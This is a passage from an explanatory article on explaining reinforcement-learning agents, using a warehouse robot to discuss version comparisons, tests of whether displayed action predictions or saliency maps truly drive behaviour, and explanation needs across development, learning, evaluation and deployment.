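Retzlaff and colleagues recommend a similar comparison of the trained agent with its untrained or pretrained version to find out what it learned. For a robot that started with an expert's rules, the comparison would list the situations in which training changed its action. The supervisor could then correct the card or decide that the robot needs more training. Retzlaff and colleagues found few methods for showing such differences between model versions. They also warn that summaries of a policy can oversimplify it, so a new card written from the robot's behaviour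 would need the same check.

### Predictions that only appear on the screen

Suppose a robot's screen shows "left: not allowed" beside the stairwell, and the robot goes up. The message may be correct even if it didn't influence the move.

The action-prediction method by Zabounidis and colleagues could easily produce a misleading display. Their network predicts which actions are allowed, and its predictions can replace the mask after training. If the true mask is still available, however, it controls the agent's choices and the engineer can discard the predictor. A robot that displayed the predictions would show the same message in both cases, but the message would explain its choice only if the predictions had replaced the mask.

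As with the concepts in a bottleneck, an engineer can test whether the predictions control the robot by changing one and watching the action. But changing "left" from forbidden to allowed may have no effect even if the predictions do control the robot, because it may prefer to go up anyway. A better test is to mark "up" as forbidden just before the robot goes up. If the predictions control the robot, it has to do something else.

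The change must also be large enough. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as allowed if its predicted probability is above 0.5, so lowering the prediction for "up" from 0.9 to 0.6 changes nothing, while lowering it to 0.4 blocks the move. An engineer who tried only the smaller change would wrongly conclude that the prediction does not affect what the agent does.

Maps that highlight the important parts of a camera image need a similar test. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that such maps can create false trust, and describe a check that removes one input at a time and compares the effect on the output with that input's importance in the explanation. If the map highlights the stairwell but the robot swerves only when the yellow tape is visible, the map shows the wrong cause for the swerve.

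### What people need to know at each stage

Retzlaff and colleagues divide an agent's life into four stages and recommend what explanations should do in each. The recommendations come from a survey and position paper, not from a test of finished systems.

| Stage | Main audience | What explanations should do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Machine-learning specialists | Allow comparison between versions, with both quick overviews and detailed accounts |
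| Learning | Experts who teach the agent | Show how their guidance affects it, quickly and in terms they understand |
| Evaluation | Task experts and specialists | Summarise what it learned, even for large models, and show what changed in training |
| Deployment | People who use the agent | Show its intentions and uncertainty quickly without distracting them |

Preference trees are suited to the learning stage because they can show a teacher that the agent is rejecting advice while there is still time to find out why. The other three checks belong mainly in evaluation. A worker in the aisle can't switch off the filter, test the robot on 60 new situations or edit its predictions, so somebody has to run these checks before the robot arrives and tell the worker the results.

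Retzlaff and colleagues suggest giving deployed agents a warning light that comes on when the agent is uncertain. This could help with unfamiliar obstacles, but it wouldn't correct the belief that a filtered robot is careful. A policy can be certain about driving into the stairwell, and the light would stay off while the filter stopped the robot. A second light that came on whenever the filter changed an action would show the worker that the filter, not the policy, had prevented the fall.
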